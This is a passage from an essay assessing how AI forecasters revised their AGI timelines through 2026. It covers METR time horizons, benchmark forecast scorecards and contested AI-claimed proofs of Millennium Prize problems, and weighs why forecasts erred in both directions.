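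In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) bases its forecasts on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. After METR improved its tests and added new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

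If the horizon doubles every four months, needing a horizon only a third as long saves about six months (4 × log₂3). On that simple calculation, roughly a third of his revision came from this last change, which was based on an impression of one model.

By August the group was less happy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and to extrapolate how fast uplift minus one doubles. As a made-up example, suppose programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. After three doublings, or 18 months, the extra would be 4 and they would work five times as fast. This measure is closer to what the group wants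 to predict, but somebody still has to decide how much uplift counts as automation.

The group's much larger revision in November followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. They calculate that AI alone made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Faster research produces better AI, which may speed up research again. If it does, forecasts that assume a steady trend will give too late a date. But METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share was 80% throughout that range, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2 at the bottom and about 2.5 at the top.

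Other forecasters have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecast dates of 15 people and groups who had made at least two precise forecasts. Most dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025, but during 2025 several moved later and only one moved earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. As FutureSearch notes, good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to put a probability at 60% next month should put it there now. The changes of direction are mildly reassuring by that standard, but the way people moved together suggests they were watching the same few charts and models.

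Mowshowitz thought many of the November revisions should have come months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving. I think this is a little harsh, because outsiders have good reason to discount a company's account of its own progress. They had less reason to discount evidence from METR, which was not selling a model.

### Chollet, Karpathy and Marcus

François Chollet had long argued that language models mostly retrieve what they have memorised. In August 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that his estimate of the time until AGI had dropped from about ten years to about five. He shortened it because recent models could adapt to unfamiliar tasks while working on them, which he regards as real but limited fluid intelligence.

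Two months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He complained that a user could not tell an agent something and expect it to remember. At Tesla he had also learned that a good demonstration is far from a reliable product. In his experience, each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

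By December his tone had changed. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes him as saying that programming was "being dramatically refactored" by new coding agents. But that remark was about one profession and was consistent with his ten-year forecast.

Gary Marcus rejects the early dates for AGI altogether. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he compares Hassabis's statements from January and early June and agrees with the January one. He says there will be no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave then, such as the lack of systems that could invent a new theory of physics or a new kind of art. So in October Hassabis and Marcus could name many of the same missing abilities and still disagree about whether AGI would arrive by 2029, because knowing which ideas are missing doesn't tell anyone how long they will take to find.

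### Do these reasons need a humanlike mind?

Hardly any of the reasons for predicting earlier dates depend on models thinking as people do. Hinton's reason depends on their thinking differently. He called the models "a completely different form of intelligence" and shortened his estimate when he stopped assuming that the brain was better. Trends in task length and benchmarks measure what models do, regardless of how they do it. AI can also speed up AI research without thinking like a human researcher, as long as its code and experiments are useful.

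Chollet's and Bengio's reasons come closer to depending on models thinking like humans, because each thought that models had begun to show an ability he associates with human intelligence. But both judged the models by their performance. Bengio wrote only that ChatGPT could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning".

Doubts about memory and continual learning begin with a comparison to people, but they also concern usefulness, because an assistant that forgets last week's correction is less useful regardless of how it thinks.

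How closely models resemble people matters indirectly when forecasters infer general ability from test scores. An employer can assume that a person who passes a difficult law exam can also read a calendar and remember a client's name, because these abilities tend to occur together in people. Hassabis calls current models "jagged intelligences" because they can do something remarkable and then fail at something elementary when the question changes slightly. A forecaster who treats a model's exam result like a person's assumes that models resemble people in a way that Beger, Mitchell and their colleagues found reason to doubt.

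### Benchmarks that came early

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored recent forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Some came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Todd found that most forecasts had been too slow:

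| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
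| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well.

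He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. This rule works well for low scores but has to fail as scores approach 100%.

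Todd was assessing his own forecasts, in an essay arguing that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Better models raise both test scores and revenue, so the five results aren't independent forecasting failures. Some cautious forecasts were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and he says there hasn't been one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts. In a survey about the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The medians were also fairly close on two tests of programming and computer use, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was higher than the score that Todd, a relative optimist on his panel, expected for a year later, so a group's accuracy can depend heavily on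 who is in it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups badly underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%.

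### The mathematics forecast and Navier–Stokes

The largest miss was on when AI would solve a long-standing open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median forecast in AI Impacts' latest survey was about 2054. Less than two years after the respondents answered, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI claims to have proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which means that the equations break down. The company published a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

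Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Mathematicians have since only partly verified the claim. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the paper do not contain the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the claim. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its $1 million prize until the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and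 mathematicians generally accept it.

Other claims followed in November:

- Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He chose the approach, and the company's model Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand.
- On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate Navier–Stokes proof, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it.
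- A committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted a proof of half of another Millennium problem, about the equations behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says they checked that the Lean code matched the problem but do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says nobody outside the two teams had reported checking this for the Riemann proof or the new Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists had certified the Riemann proof, but agrees that no outsider had checked the Navier–Stokes proof.

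The median forecast of 2054 now looks about 28 years too late. It could still be right only if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the many other solutions AI companies announced that autumn turn out to be wrong. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, in July 2025. Todd recalls that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

A forecaster with good judgement can still give a low probability to an event that then happens. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by December 2027, so if the proof stands, he scores 0.93², or 0.86. But events that deserve a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen, so it takes many questions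 to tell whether a forecaster has poor judgement or was just unlucky.

The survey's median is harder to score, because someone whose 50% date was 2054 may also have given 2026 some chance. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that a good median should be too early about as often as it is too late. In an older survey it reviews, the median respondent correctly expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, but AI could explain its moves in a computer game in 2022, four years earlier than forecast.

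### Forecasts that came too soon

Hinton made a famous mistake in the other direction in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Reading scans turned out to be only part of the job, so a forecast about one task may not hold for a whole occupation. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, but this did not happen across the industry.

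*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measures its authors have checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The 65% figure depends on their preference for averaging by category, which gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid progress in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. Todd notes that it gave the leading company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

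Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has overestimated AI progress and later underestimated it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he says he had seen fairly compelling arguments that METR's 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by that August. The horizon didn't reach eight hours, although it was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

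### What this record can't settle

Until AGI arrives, people can show that a forecast of it was too early, but not that it was too late. Simon's deadline of 1985 has passed, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2100 is wrong. People can check a benchmark forecast for errors in either direction, because the score is known by a set date. The same period can therefore produce many AGI forecasts that were too early and many benchmark forecasts that underestimated progress, and sceptics and enthusiasts can each cite the ones they prefer.

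Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Predictions that AGI will arrive soon help AI companies raise money and recruit staff. Hassabis accused people in his own industry of wanting to turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. But not all incentives favour early dates. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and the AI Futures Project is known mainly for a scenario with a date in its title. Bengio, who had built his career on making AI more capable, wrote that it was painful to accept that the work might be dangerous, and that biases probably still affected his thinking.

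Forecasters can also change their definition of AGI when they change their dates. In January, Hassabis's definition required AGI to match Einstein and Picasso and to control a body as well as an athlete does. Free Press Journal's account of his October forecast mentions only cognitive abilities. His test is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead describes the test with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either test would be very hard, but if AGI no longer requires physical ability, his estimate is shorter partly because the target is easier.

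The most serious gap is between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to internal data from OpenAI and Google, the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's trend predicts. He says the length of task OpenAI's models could handle with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real projects have unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds.

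METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled doesn't fully answer Naam's argument, because it relies partly on an index that combines benchmark scores. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, where the acceleration may be greatest. If Anthropic published figures like OpenAI's, forecasters could check whether faster gains on tests had also enabled its models to finish longer real tasks.
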